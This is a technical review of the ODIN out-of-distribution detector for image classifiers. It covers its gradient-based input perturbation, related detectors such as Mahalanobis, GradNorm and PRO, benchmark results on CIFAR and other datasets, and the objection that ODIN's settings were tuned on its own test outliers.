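Liang and colleagues measured the gradient norms of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. At T = 1000, familiar images tended to have larger norms than images from most of the outlier sets. Among images with the same softmax score, the familiar ones also had larger norms on average. The same pattern appeared in the two Wide ResNets and at T = 1.

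The comparison of gradient norms matters most for images with equal scores. If the norm depended only on the score, these images would still have equal scores after the step, and a small enough step would not change the ranking of any images.

This pattern has been observed but not proven. Training rewards a network for labeling its training images correctly but does not directly constrain its gradients for other images. Liang and colleagues relate their finding to research on adversarial examples, which shows that tiny changes can greatly alter a network's scores for familiar images. That explains why familiar images can have large gradients, but not why outliers should have smaller ones.

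The effect on detection gives further evidence. Liang and colleagues tested each set of outliers with settings chosen for the other sets, which makes it possible to compare results with and without the perturbation at the same temperature. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 at T = 1000 was:

| Outliers | Without perturbation | With ε = 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (objects), cropped patches | 6.6% | 4.3% |
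| TinyImageNet, whole images shrunk | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN (scenes), whole images shrunk | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN (scenes), whole images shrunk | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| LSUN, cropped patches | 8.1% | 13.8% |

For three of the five sets, the perturbation cut the remaining errors by about half. It made detection clearly worse for patches cropped from LSUN scenes, so the assumption about gradients was unreliable for one kind of outlier even in the original experiments. The larger Wide ResNet behaved similarly. With the perturbation chosen for iSUN, its FPR95 on that set fell from 28.9% to 21.3%. On the LSUN patches, however, its FPR95 rose from 21.8% to at least 28.1% with the settings chosen for any other set.

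### The size of the step

Under the first-order formula, a larger ε always widens the gap between two images with different gradient norms. The formula is less reliable for larger steps because the gradient changes as the image changes. Doubling ε doubles the first-order increase but quadruples the second-order term, which depends on how the gradient changes. Liang and colleagues found that a very large ε made detection worse, which they think is likely due to higher-order terms.

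Suppose the familiar image's U₁ rises by 2000ε − 500,000ε² and the unfamiliar image's by 600ε − 50,000ε². At ε = 0.0014, the familiar image's U₁ rises more, by 1.82 compared with 0.74. At ε = 0.004, the familiar image's U₁ does not rise at all, while the unfamiliar image's rises by 1.6. A large step can also move an image into a region where the network predicts a different class, and the gradient at the starting point does not indicate what happens there.

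Liang and colleagues describe choosing ε for each set of outliers from 21 evenly spaced values between 0 and 0.004. The published settings also include 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.0011, which are not among those values, so the search must have been finer in some cases. The selected values, leaving out the tests with CIFAR-20 as outliers, were:

| Network | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-80 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
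|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0 or 0.0014 | 0.0020 to 0.0036 | 0.0018 to 0.0038 |
| Larger Wide ResNet | 0 to 0.0014 | 0.0002 to 0.0004 | 0.0024 to 0.0038 |
| Smaller Wide ResNet | 0 to 0.0016 | 0.0002 to 0.0004 | 0.0014 to 0.0038 |

For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the team selected a step size of 0.0014 for every set of outliers except the LSUN patches, for which it selected 0. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the team selected its largest step size, 0.0038, for the same patches on all three networks. Whether the perturbation helps therefore depends on the combination of network, training data and outliers.

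The selected values of ε for the Wide ResNets also differ sharply between CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-100, although CIFAR-80 consists of 80 of the 100 classes. A value that suits one trained network may be several times too large for another with the same design and nearly the same training data. For CIFAR-20, the selected values were only 0.0002 for DenseNet and the smaller Wide ResNet and 0.00005 for the larger one, which is consistent with ODIN's small improvement on that dataset.

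All of these values came from tuning on outliers, although later researchers chose ε from familiar images alone.

### The same step in other detectors

The step can be used with any score that has a gradient with respect to the input. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to a detector based on distance instead of confidence. For each class, they averaged the network's internal features over the training images. The score of a new input is

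$$M(x) = \max_c\; -(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here h(x) is the input's list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average for class c, and Σ describes how the features vary within the classes. The score M(x) is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. The perturbation $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x M(x))$ moves the input so that its features come closer to the nearest class average.

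For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, the perturbation raised the Mahalanobis detector's TNR95 from 54.5% to 92.3%. ODIN reached 86.6% in the same test. When Lee and colleagues also used features from earlier layers, the perturbation raised TNR95 from 91.5% to 96.4%.

These results do not confirm Liang and colleagues' explanation, because the Mahalanobis score depends on different properties of the input. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) took a similar network and discarded the nine feature directions along which the training images varied most. A classifier using the remaining directions was only 20.5% accurate, but a Mahalanobis detector using them had an AUROC of 94.1% on the house numbers, as good as with all the directions. The detector was therefore relying on information that the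 classifier hardly uses. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested a version of the detector that ignores the classes and measures the distance to the average of all training images. With features from several layers, the perturbation raised this version's AUROC from 98.3% to 99.1%.

*VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines ODIN's perturbation with a different score, for networks trained on "long-tailed" data, in which some classes have many examples and others very few. It perturbs each image as ODIN does and then computes the negative energy, $T\log\sum_i \exp(f_i(x)/T)$, which is high when at least one logit is high. The perturbation follows the gradient of the log-softmax probability, not that of the negative energy. Since lowering the competing logits also raises that probability, the step does not necessarily raise the negative energy.

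On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, replacing the plain energy score with the version that includes ODIN's perturbation gave these average AUROCs:

| Training method | Energy score | With ODIN's perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Re-weighting of rare classes | 67.8% | 73.8% |
| τ-norm, another correction for rare classes | 72.2% | 75.2% |
| VMF-GOS | 70.3% | 77.1% |

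Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to a part of their training that pushes the energies of familiar images and artificial outliers apart. The table supports this only partly, because Re-weighting does not include that part and its AUROC still rose by 6.0 percentage points, close to the 6.8 points for VMF-GOS. The results do show that how a network is trained can determine whether the perturbation helps.

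Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, used the perturbation for a different purpose. Their detector compares the activity inside a skin-disease classifier with its activity on familiar images, and searches each layer for the group of units that deviates most. They deliberately chose settings that made the ordinary softmax score useless, with an AUROC of 50%. The resulting ε of 0.2 was a thousand times the 0.0002 they used for ordinary ODIN in one of their tests. A perturbation that large changes the image substantially, and the first-order argument no longer applies.

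The perturbation helped when the outliers were pictures taken with ordinary cameras and phones instead of the specialized equipment used for the training images. Scanning the first convolutional layer gave an AUROC of 41.6% without the perturbation and 85.4% with it. Combining eight layers raised this to 91.0%, compared with 74.5% for ODIN. But for two diseases missing from the training data, the perturbation lowered the first layer's AUROC, from 50.9% to 47.6% for one and from 62.5% to 39.8% for the other. Those pictures came from the same collection as the training images, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the added noise blurs the features that distinguish one disease from another.

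### Using gradient size as the score

If gradients differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a detector could measure their size directly, without changing the image. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) does this with a method called GradNorm. GradNorm compares the network's probabilities with an even split among all classes and computes how the difference would change with each weight in the last layer. The score is the 1-norm of that gradient. ODIN instead takes gradients with respect to the pixels and uses them only to change the image.

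Huang and colleagues showed that their score simplifies to a product of two sums:

$$\frac{1}{NT}\left(\sum_k |h_k(x)|\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |1 - N S_i(x;T)|\right)$$

The first sum measures the size of the features entering the last layer, and the second measures how far the probabilities are from an even split. On an ImageNet classifier, GradNorm's average FPR95 over four sets of outliers was 54.7%, compared with 73.0% for ODIN and 77.0% for the baseline. Each sum did much worse alone, with FPR95s of 71.0% and 73.2%.

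In these tests, familiar images had larger gradients than outliers when the target was an even split, but smaller ones when the target was the predicted class. Huang and colleagues expected this reversal, because training reduces the loss for the correct class and leaves little gradient for most familiar images. ODIN's gradient has the same property at T = 1. As the probability of the predicted class approaches 100%, the weights of all its competitors approach zero, and the gradient usually shrinks with them. The reversal can still be consistent with Liang and colleagues' finding, because they reduced the influence of confidence by comparing images with equal scores, and they measured pixel gradients instead of weight gradients.

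Whether familiar inputs have larger gradients than outliers depends on the choice of target. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) reports larger weight gradients for outliers than for familiar images when the target is a "confounding label", which combines several classes.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, question whether detectors such as GradNorm need gradients. They trained each network on one of three datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers or CIFAR-10) and used the other two as outliers. Over the six combinations, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 90.6%, while its second sum alone, which requires only the network's probabilities, averaged 93.5%.

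Huang and colleagues' results show that the second sum alone did much worse than GradNorm on ImageNet, so the size of the features can also matter. But a detector can compute both sums in a single forward pass. Igoe and colleagues conclude that the information in the features and probabilities explains the success of these detectors better than anything special about gradients. Their argument does not transfer directly to ODIN, because the gradient with respect to the pixels depends on every layer of the network and does not reduce to the same two sums.

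### Lowering the score instead

The most direct challenge to ODIN's explanation comes from a method that moves images in the opposite direction. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced PRO, short for Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection. It tries to lower each image's score, on the assumption that the scores of outliers fall further than those of familiar images. For a score S(x), PRO repeats the step

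$$x_{t} = x_{t-1} - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x S(x_{t-1})\right)$$

up to seven times, recording the score before the first step and after each one. The lowest recorded score becomes the final score. Taking the minimum is necessary because a downhill step can overshoot. Chen and colleagues found that large steps increased the scores of many outliers, although the gradient at the starting point indicated a decrease.

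They tested PRO on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over three training runs. The AUROCs for the plain softmax score, ODIN and PRO applied to the softmax score were:

| Outliers | Baseline | ODIN | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 82.2% | 88.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 88.9% | 83.6% | 90.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.6% | 95.2% | 91.0% |
| House numbers | 91.5% | 84.6% | 92.4% |
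| Textures | 89.9% | 86.9% | 89.1% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 88.9% | 85.1% | 89.7% |

PRO did better than the baseline on four of the six sets, though only by about one percentage point. ODIN beat the baseline only on handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues attribute ODIN's losses on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose images resemble the training data, to its effect on outliers that already have high scores. The perturbation raises these scores further, while familiar images with scores near the maximum have little room to rise. This explanation works at T = 1, where the softmax score cannot exceed 100%, but it is less convincing at T = 1000, where scores stay far below that limit and U₁ can keep growing.

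To first order, PRO's downward step lowers an image's score by the same amount that ODIN's upward step would raise it, and this amount grows with the gradient norm. If familiar images had larger gradient norms than outliers with the same score, PRO would tend to lower their scores more and make the ranking worse. PRO's improvements suggest that many of these outliers had larger gradient norms than familiar images with the same score.

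Temperature does not resolve the conflict, because Liang and colleagues observed their pattern at both T = 1 and T = 1000. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of PRO with temperature scaling, giving T = 1000 as an example setting on CIFAR-10. This version averaged an AUROC of 91.5% over the same six sets, compared with 86.3% for ODIN. The two teams used different networks and mostly different outliers. PRO also takes several steps and keeps the minimum score, so effects beyond the first order could explain part of the difference. Measuring gradient norms at equal scores on Chen and colleagues' networks would be a more direct test.

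PRO gives a theoretical argument for one side of its assumption, which applies to networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks. Suppose that the average loss on familiar images stays below a number L even under the worst perturbation of size ε. The loss is $-\log p$, where p is the probability of the correct class, so the average of the lowest reachable $\log p$ is above −L. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the lowest reachable p is above $e^{-L}$. With L = 0.2, for example, this average is above 81%. This limits how far the scores of familiar images can fall, but there is no similar guarantee for outliers, which play no part in the training, so the argument does not prove that their scores fall further.

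The CIFAR-10 experiments fit this reasoning. PRO raised the average AUROC of generalized entropy, a score that combines several class probabilities, from 92.1% to 95.0% on a network trained for robustness and from 90.3% to 91.8% on the ordinary networks. PRO brought almost no benefit on ImageNet, where the softmax score's AUROC rose from 76.0% to 76.9% for outliers that resemble the training data and from 85.2% to 85.5% for the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes. They found that the same perturbation lowered the scores of familiar images more in networks with more classes, which reduced the difference that PRO relies on.

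An attacker can also use gradients to raise an outlier's score until the detector accepts it.

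## The complete detector and its first results

The full detector combines the temperature, the perturbation and the baseline's threshold. Before using it, an operator chooses T and ε and sets δ, for example so that 95% of held-out familiar images score above it. ODIN then handles each new image x in five steps:

1. Run x through the network and note the class ŷ with the largest logit.
2. Divide the logits by T and compute the gradient of $\log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)$ with respect to the input values.
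3. Move every input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, which produces the changed image $\tilde{x}$.
4. Run $\tilde{x}$ through the network and compute its softmax score, $S(\tilde{x};T) = \max_i S_i(\tilde{x};T)$.
5. If the score is above δ, accept x and return the label ŷ. Otherwise, reject x as out-of-distribution.

In the earlier example of two images with different gradient norms, the familiar image had a final score of about 0.10052 and the unfamiliar one about 0.10035. A threshold of 0.1004 would accept the familiar image and reject the unfamiliar one.

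Because the label comes from the original image, the classifier's accuracy on a full test set stays the same, unlike with some detectors that require retraining.

The code that Liang and colleagues published as *ODIN* divides ε by each color channel's standard deviation before changing the normalized values, so the published step sizes refer to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The code does not clip the changed values to the valid range, so a fully white pixel can become slightly brighter than white.

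Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, estimate that ODIN's additional passes through the network make it at least three times slower than the baseline, because a backward pass usually takes longer than a forward one. They timed a DenseNet on single CIFAR-10 images. On a graphics card, the baseline took 11.6 milliseconds and the perturbation procedure took 39.2. On a desktop processor, the baseline took 18.1 milliseconds and the perturbation procedure took 242.4, about 13 times as long.

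All the extra computation comes from the perturbation. When ε = 0, steps 2 and 3 have no effect, and one forward pass is enough. The `detectors` software library skips the gradient calculation in that case.

### The 2017 experiments

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN in 2017 on 32 × 32 pixel images. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet and two Wide ResNets, one with 28 layers and one with 40 narrower layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The DenseNet mislabeled 4.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 22.4% of the CIFAR-100 ones. The 28-layer Wide ResNet, the larger of the two, mislabeled 3.7% and 19.9%.

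Five of the seven outlier sets were photographs of objects or scenes. The team used TinyImageNet and LSUN both as cropped patches and as whole photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and iSUN only as shrunk photographs.

The other two sets were random noise. For uniform noise, the code draws every color value at random between 0 and 1. For Gaussian noise, it draws each value from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, then clips it to the same range, which sets more than 60% of the values to exactly 0 or 1.

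The table gives FPR95, in percent, for the baseline and then for ODIN, with T and ε tuned on outliers from each set.

| Outliers | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Larger Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-80 | Smaller Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 72.9 → 22.7 | 66.9 → 43.3 |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.7 → 7.5 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 84.4 → 46.3 | 78.1 → 55.1 |
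| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.1 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 67.1 → 20.9 | 74.9 → 35.9 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6 → 4.8 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 84.9 → 45.9 | 77.9 → 50.0 |
| iSUN, shrunk | 37.2 → 6.3 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 86.1 → 50.2 | 79.5 → 52.9 |

The figure of 8.1% for the DenseNet on LSUN patches comes from a separate test of the same setup that gave 8.7% earlier.

The result in the top left corner became ODIN's headline figure. The AUROC in this test rose from 95.3% to 99.1%.

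ODIN reduced FPR95 in every row, but by different amounts. On CIFAR-10, it eliminated about 80% to 90% of the DenseNet's wrong acceptances but only 38% to 50% of the larger Wide ResNet's. The two networks had similar baseline results, and the Wide ResNet was the more accurate classifier. A network's accuracy therefore does not indicate how much ODIN will help.

ODIN still made many errors when the network was trained on more classes. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it reduced FPR95 on shrunk TinyImageNet images from 82.2% to 44.3%, which means the detector still accepted almost half of the outliers.

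ODIN usually detected noise images easily. Its FPR95 on noise was 0.0% for both CIFAR-10 networks in the table. With ODIN, the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-80 accepted about 1% of noise images, down from nearly all of them. But the smaller Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-80 still accepted 48.6% of the uniform noise images.

Liang and colleagues also tried ODIN on a small classifier for handwritten digits, using temperature scaling without input perturbation. The baseline was already almost perfect on four of the five outlier sets. On the fifth, a set of printed letters, FPR95 fell from 10.3% to 8.7%.

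In a few of the Wide ResNet tests on CIFAR-10, ODIN improved FPR95 but not AUPR-In, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPR-In summarizes what share of the accepted images is familiar as the threshold varies. The two measures can disagree because FPR95 depends on a single threshold, while AUPR-In is sensitive to outliers with the highest scores. If a detector rejects more outliers at that threshold but gives the remaining ones some of the highest scores, FPR95 improves but AUPR-In may not.

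### Repeat tests and flaws in the outlier images

Macêdo and colleagues reproduced the large gains on similar data with networks they trained themselves. Their outliers were images of house numbers and shrunken images from TinyImageNet and LSUN. They scored inputs by entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, instead of by the largest probability. Adding ODIN reduced the average FPR95 of a DenseNet from 46.7% to 8.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.7% to 35.6% on CIFAR-100. Like the original team, they chose ODIN's settings using outliers.

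The gain was smaller in pytorch-ood's *ODIN* example for CIFAR-100, which uses another Wide ResNet and a fixed ε of 0.002. The AUROC rose from 74.6% to 80.8% for shrunk TinyImageNet images, but only from 86.3% to 86.9% for cropped ones. The example does not test the complete method because it keeps the library's default settings, which leave the temperature out of the final score.

*CSI* (2020) found that the shrunk LSUN and ImageNet pictures commonly used as outliers contain artificial noise from faulty image processing, so a detector could react to this noise instead of the unfamiliar content. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) compared several ways of shrinking LSUN photographs. Existing detectors had unusually low false positive rates when the shrinking method copied the nearest pixel instead of blending neighboring ones. Of the methods compared, this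 was the most similar to the one used to make the standard set.

The 2017 results for shrunk images may therefore overstate ODIN's performance, although neither finding shows by how much. The flaw does not explain the results on cropped patches, which were easier to detect than the shrunk images for the CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-100 networks in the table.

### Outliers that resemble the training data

The most demanding of the 2017 tests used CIFAR images as outliers for other CIFAR images. CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20 come from the same collection and differ only in their classes, so a detector cannot rely on differences in image processing. Liang and colleagues obtained these results:

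| Training data | Outliers | Network | FPR95, baseline → ODIN | AUROC, baseline → ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | DenseNet | 84.1% → 81.1% | 76.6% → 77.8% |
| CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | Larger Wide ResNet | 80.4% → 78.3% | 79.2% → 80.4% |
| CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | Smaller Wide ResNet | 82.4% → 78.4% | 76.8% → 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 57.1% → 47.2% | 89.0% → 89.8% |
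| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 81.8% → 81.4% | 76.1% → 76.7% |

In four of the five tests, ODIN accepted more than three quarters of the outliers, even with settings chosen to detect them. The exception was the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The team suggests that this network did better than the one trained on CIFAR-100 because it classified images more accurately.

To check whether similarity explains the difficulty, Liang and colleagues measured the distance between each outlier set and the training data. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to zero when two collections appear to come from the same distribution. The cropped patches were 0.40 and 0.43 from CIFAR-80, and the DenseNet's FPR95 on them was about 22%. The shrunk images were 0.095 to 0.120 away, with FPR95s of about 46% to 50%, and CIFAR-20 was 0.057 away, with an FPR95 of about 81%. ODIN thus worked best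 on the outliers that were farthest from the training data by this measure.

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) later repeated the comparison and found even less benefit when the classifier was trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and the other dataset supplied the out-of-distribution inputs. ODIN's AUROC was 85.8% for the classifier trained on CIFAR-10, slightly below the baseline's 86.7%, and 78.5% for the one trained on CIFAR-100, where the baseline reached 78.1%.

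### Low scores and wrong labels

Some familiar images also receive low scores, and the classifier is more likely to mislabel them. Liang and colleagues set the DenseNet's threshold so that the detector accepted 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The DenseNet labeled 98.5% of the accepted images correctly, but only about 82% of the rejected ones.

Of 10,000 familiar images, this threshold would accept 8,000, of which the classifier would mislabel about 120, and reject 2,000, of which it would mislabel about 360. Rejecting a fifth of the images would prevent three quarters of the mistakes, but it would also withhold about 1,640 correct answers. For a system that can pass difficult cases to a person, some false alarms about familiar images are useful because the classifier would have been wrong.

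The overlap also makes outliers harder to identify. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* reports that every detector tested with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 was much better at distinguishing outliers from correctly labeled familiar images than from mislabeled ones.

However, ODIN's score can be worse than the baseline at finding a classifier's mistakes. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested how well several detectors separate familiar images that a network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 93.1% for the baseline and 82.0% for ODIN. ODIN did better on outliers, with an average FPR95 of 30.7%, compared with 48.6% for the baseline. The same pattern appeared in the two other kinds of network they tested.

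Zhu and colleagues explain that methods for detecting outliers often compress the scores of familiar images, which makes correct and incorrect labels harder to separate. The four-class example from the discussion of temperature shows one way this can happen. The familiar input with logits (10, 9, 0, 0) clearly belongs to one of the first two classes, but their logits are close, so its ordinary softmax score is only 0.731. At T = 1000, the large gaps between the top logit and the two zeros dominate the score, and the input ranks as clearly familiar. This ranking is correct for detecting outliers, but it makes a likely labeling mistake harder to spot.

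How well ODIN detects mistakes depends on its settings. *DOCTOR* (2021) found almost no difference between ODIN and the ordinary softmax score at detecting mistakes on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 94.2% and 93.8%. In its tests on mistakes and outliers, it treats ODIN with the original settings as a separate variant. ODIN is identical to the baseline at T = 1 and ε = 0, so settings chosen for detecting mistakes can avoid most of the loss, but ODIN may detect outliers poorly with those settings.

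Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose using two scores with separate thresholds. They use the first to decide whether the input is familiar and the second to decide whether to trust the label. If ODIN is the first score, the ordinary softmax score could be the second, with almost no extra computation because step 1 already produces the logits. The input with logits (10, 9, 0, 0) could then pass the first check but fail the second if the system required at least 80% confidence.

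Their experiments with other pairs of scores support the idea mainly for outliers that differ greatly from the training data. When the outliers resembled the training data, adding a specialized outlier score to the ordinary softmax score helped little.

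## The objection that ODIN was tuned on its test outliers

In each test, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using outliers from the same dataset they then tested ODIN on. Several later papers object that this makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

### The tuning procedure

For each combination of a trained network and an outlier dataset, Liang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

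1. They set aside 1,000 randomly chosen images from the outlier dataset.
2. They tried ten temperatures (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1000) with 21 values of ε, from 0 to 0.004 in steps of 0.0002. This gives 210 combinations.
3. They kept the combination that made the fewest errors on the 1,000 images. The final version of the paper measures errors by FPR95, and an earlier version by the share of wrong decisions at the best possible threshold.
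4. They tested ODIN with these settings on the rest of the same dataset. This left 9,000 images for TinyImageNet and LSUN, and 7,925 for iSUN.

The outliers influenced only T and ε. Once these are fixed, the threshold δ that accepts 95% of familiar images depends on the familiar images alone.

The tuning used no test images, and it set only two numbers, which left little room to fit the peculiarities of 1,000 images. An FPR95 of 7.5% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so luck in drawing the tuning images cannot explain why the DenseNet's FPR95 on shrunk TinyImageNet images fell from 40.7% to 7.5%. Liang and colleagues also repeated the tuning with 200 to 2,000 outliers for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, each time testing on 8,000 other outliers. FPR95 tended to stabilize once the tuning set had more than 1,000 images.

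However, the tuning and test images came from the same distribution. They showed the same kinds of subject and had been cropped or shrunk in the same way, so the search found the settings that worked best for that kind of outlier. The baseline has no settings to tune, so it could not benefit in this way.

The 210 combinations also include T = 1 with ε = 0, which is the baseline. A search that keeps the best combination will rarely do worse than the baseline on outliers of the same kind, so it is not surprising that ODIN reduced FPR95 on nearly every dataset. The size of the reductions is stronger evidence for ODIN, because the search did not guarantee large ones.

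*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) describes ODIN's settings as tailored to each source of anomalies, and therefore does not treat its results as directly comparable with ODIN's. Its method, Outlier Exposure, trains the network on a large collection of outliers but keeps the test outliers out of training and tuning. In the accompanying code release, *outlier exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) write that their method, unlike ODIN, does not need a separate model for each outlier dataset. Strictly speaking, ODIN uses the same network for every outlier dataset and changes only T and ε.

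Hendrycks and colleagues object to preparing a detector with the same kind of outliers it will later be tested on. They accept the use of other outliers, and provide 300,000 images for training, from which they removed pictures in the classes of CIFAR, LSUN and Places.

### Why separate settings matter in practice

A deployed detector has to use the same temperature and perturbation size for every input. It cannot switch to the settings for cropped scenes when it receives one, because that would require identifying the type of input first.

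The DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 illustrates the cost. Suppose that half the outliers are shrunk TinyImageNet images and half are patches cropped from LSUN. At T = 1000, the two selected step sizes give these values of FPR95:

| Settings | TinyImageNet, shrunk | LSUN, cropped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.0014 | 7.5% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| ε = 0 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Separate settings for each | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.8% |

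The last row gives the published results, which neither setting achieves on its own. An intermediate ε might do better than either, but Liang and colleagues did not include one in their transfer tests for this network.

People who deploy a detector usually have no sample of the outliers it will receive, so they cannot repeat ODIN's tuning procedure. This would matter little if settings tuned on whatever outliers were available also worked on others, so the objection depends largely on how well the settings transfer.

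### Liang and colleagues' transfer tests

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on one outlier dataset at a time and tested it on the others. Different tuning sets could give quite similar false positive rates on the three sets of shrunken photographs. For each tuning set, they chose the T and ε that minimized FPR95 on 1,000 of its images, set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, and measured FPR95 on 9,000 images from each of the other datasets. They did this for seven outlier datasets and two networks, both trained on CIFAR-10.

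For the DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets led to the same settings and so to identical results. Even settings tuned on random noise reduced FPR95 on cropped TinyImageNet images from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3%, the same result as settings tuned on those images. Tuning on noise is useful in practice because anyone can generate noise without collecting outliers.

The exception was cropped LSUN. Tuning on it switched off the perturbation, which doubled FPR95 on shrunk TinyImageNet images from 7.5% to 14.9%. It also raised FPR95 on one kind of noise from 0.0% to 4.5%. (The published tables label two columns as cropped LSUN. The second appears to be shrunk LSUN, because its settings give the larger Wide ResNet its best result on that dataset.)

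Averaging the published figures over the five sets of photographs shows how much the tuning set mattered:

| Outliers used for tuning | DenseNet, average FPR95 | Larger Wide ResNet, average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as in each test | 6.2% | 21.9% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 7.3% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 7.3% | 25.2% |
| LSUN, cropped | 10.5% | 27.3% |
| None (baseline) | 37.1% | 39.0% |

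ODIN kept most of its advantage over the baseline even with the worst of these tuning sets. The Wide ResNet lost more of that advantage than the DenseNet did, keeping about four fifths of it when the team tuned on noise. ODIN did better than the baseline on both networks with every combination of tuning and test set.

These tests answer the objection well for CIFAR-10, but Liang and colleagues published no such tests for networks trained on CIFAR-80 or CIFAR-100, where the selected settings varied more. For example, tuning the CIFAR-100 DenseNet on noise would have set T to 1, although every set of photographs needed a high temperature.

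The seven datasets are also more alike than outliers in practice may be. Two are noise, and the other five come from only three collections of photographs. None contains outliers as similar to the training data as CIFAR-20 is to CIFAR-80. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of tuning set can significantly change the performance of existing detectors.

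### OD-test: a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, turned the transfer question into a general test procedure, called OD-test. It uses three datasets at a time: one of familiar images, one of outliers for tuning and a different one of outliers for testing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the training images of the familiar dataset.
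2. Choose the detector's settings, including its threshold, so that it best separates held-out familiar images from the tuning outliers.
3. Measure the detector's accuracy on other familiar images and the test outliers, giving both groups equal weight. Guessing would achieve 50%.
4. Repeat this for every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

For example, the familiar images could come from CIFAR-10, the tuning outliers could be handwritten digits, and the test outliers could be small pictures of objects from TinyImageNet. A detector that has only learned to recognize digits would then fail.

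Six datasets each served in turn as the in-distribution dataset. The smallest images were handwritten digits and grayscale images of clothing, with 784 input values each. The largest were 96 × 96 pixel color photographs from STL-10, with 27,648 values each. A set of printed letters and two kinds of noise served only as outliers. Four of the in-distribution datasets had eight compatible outlier sets, and the other two had seven.

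In the ordinary two-dataset comparison, which uses the same outlier dataset for tuning and testing, this gives 4 × 8 + 2 × 7 = 46 pairs. OD-test tunes on one outlier dataset and tests on another, which gives 4 × 8 × 7 + 2 × 7 × 6 = 308 combinations. Shafaei and colleagues tested 34 detector variants on all 308, using VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks. For ODIN, they searched the range of T and ε that Liang and colleagues had suggested.

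The contrast between the two procedures was most striking for an ordinary binary classifier trained to distinguish familiar images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset.

If an operator had a good sample of the outliers to come, a binary classifier trained on that sample could detect them, and ODIN would hardly be needed. A detector like ODIN is valuable mainly when no such sample exists, and ODIN's original protocol did not test that situation.

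Shafaei and colleagues found that the two-dataset comparison overstated accuracy most for the methods that could adapt most to the tuning outliers. ODIN has much less room to overfit than the binary classifier because it has only three parameters to tune (T, ε and δ), while the classifier has millions of weights.

ODIN did best of the methods tested on the high-dimensional images, outperforming the softmax baseline, groups of five networks that vote, and a model that estimates how probable each image is. It was also less sensitive than the baseline to the choice of network. On the smallest images, comparing each input with its nearest neighbors in the training set worked at least as well as the other methods.

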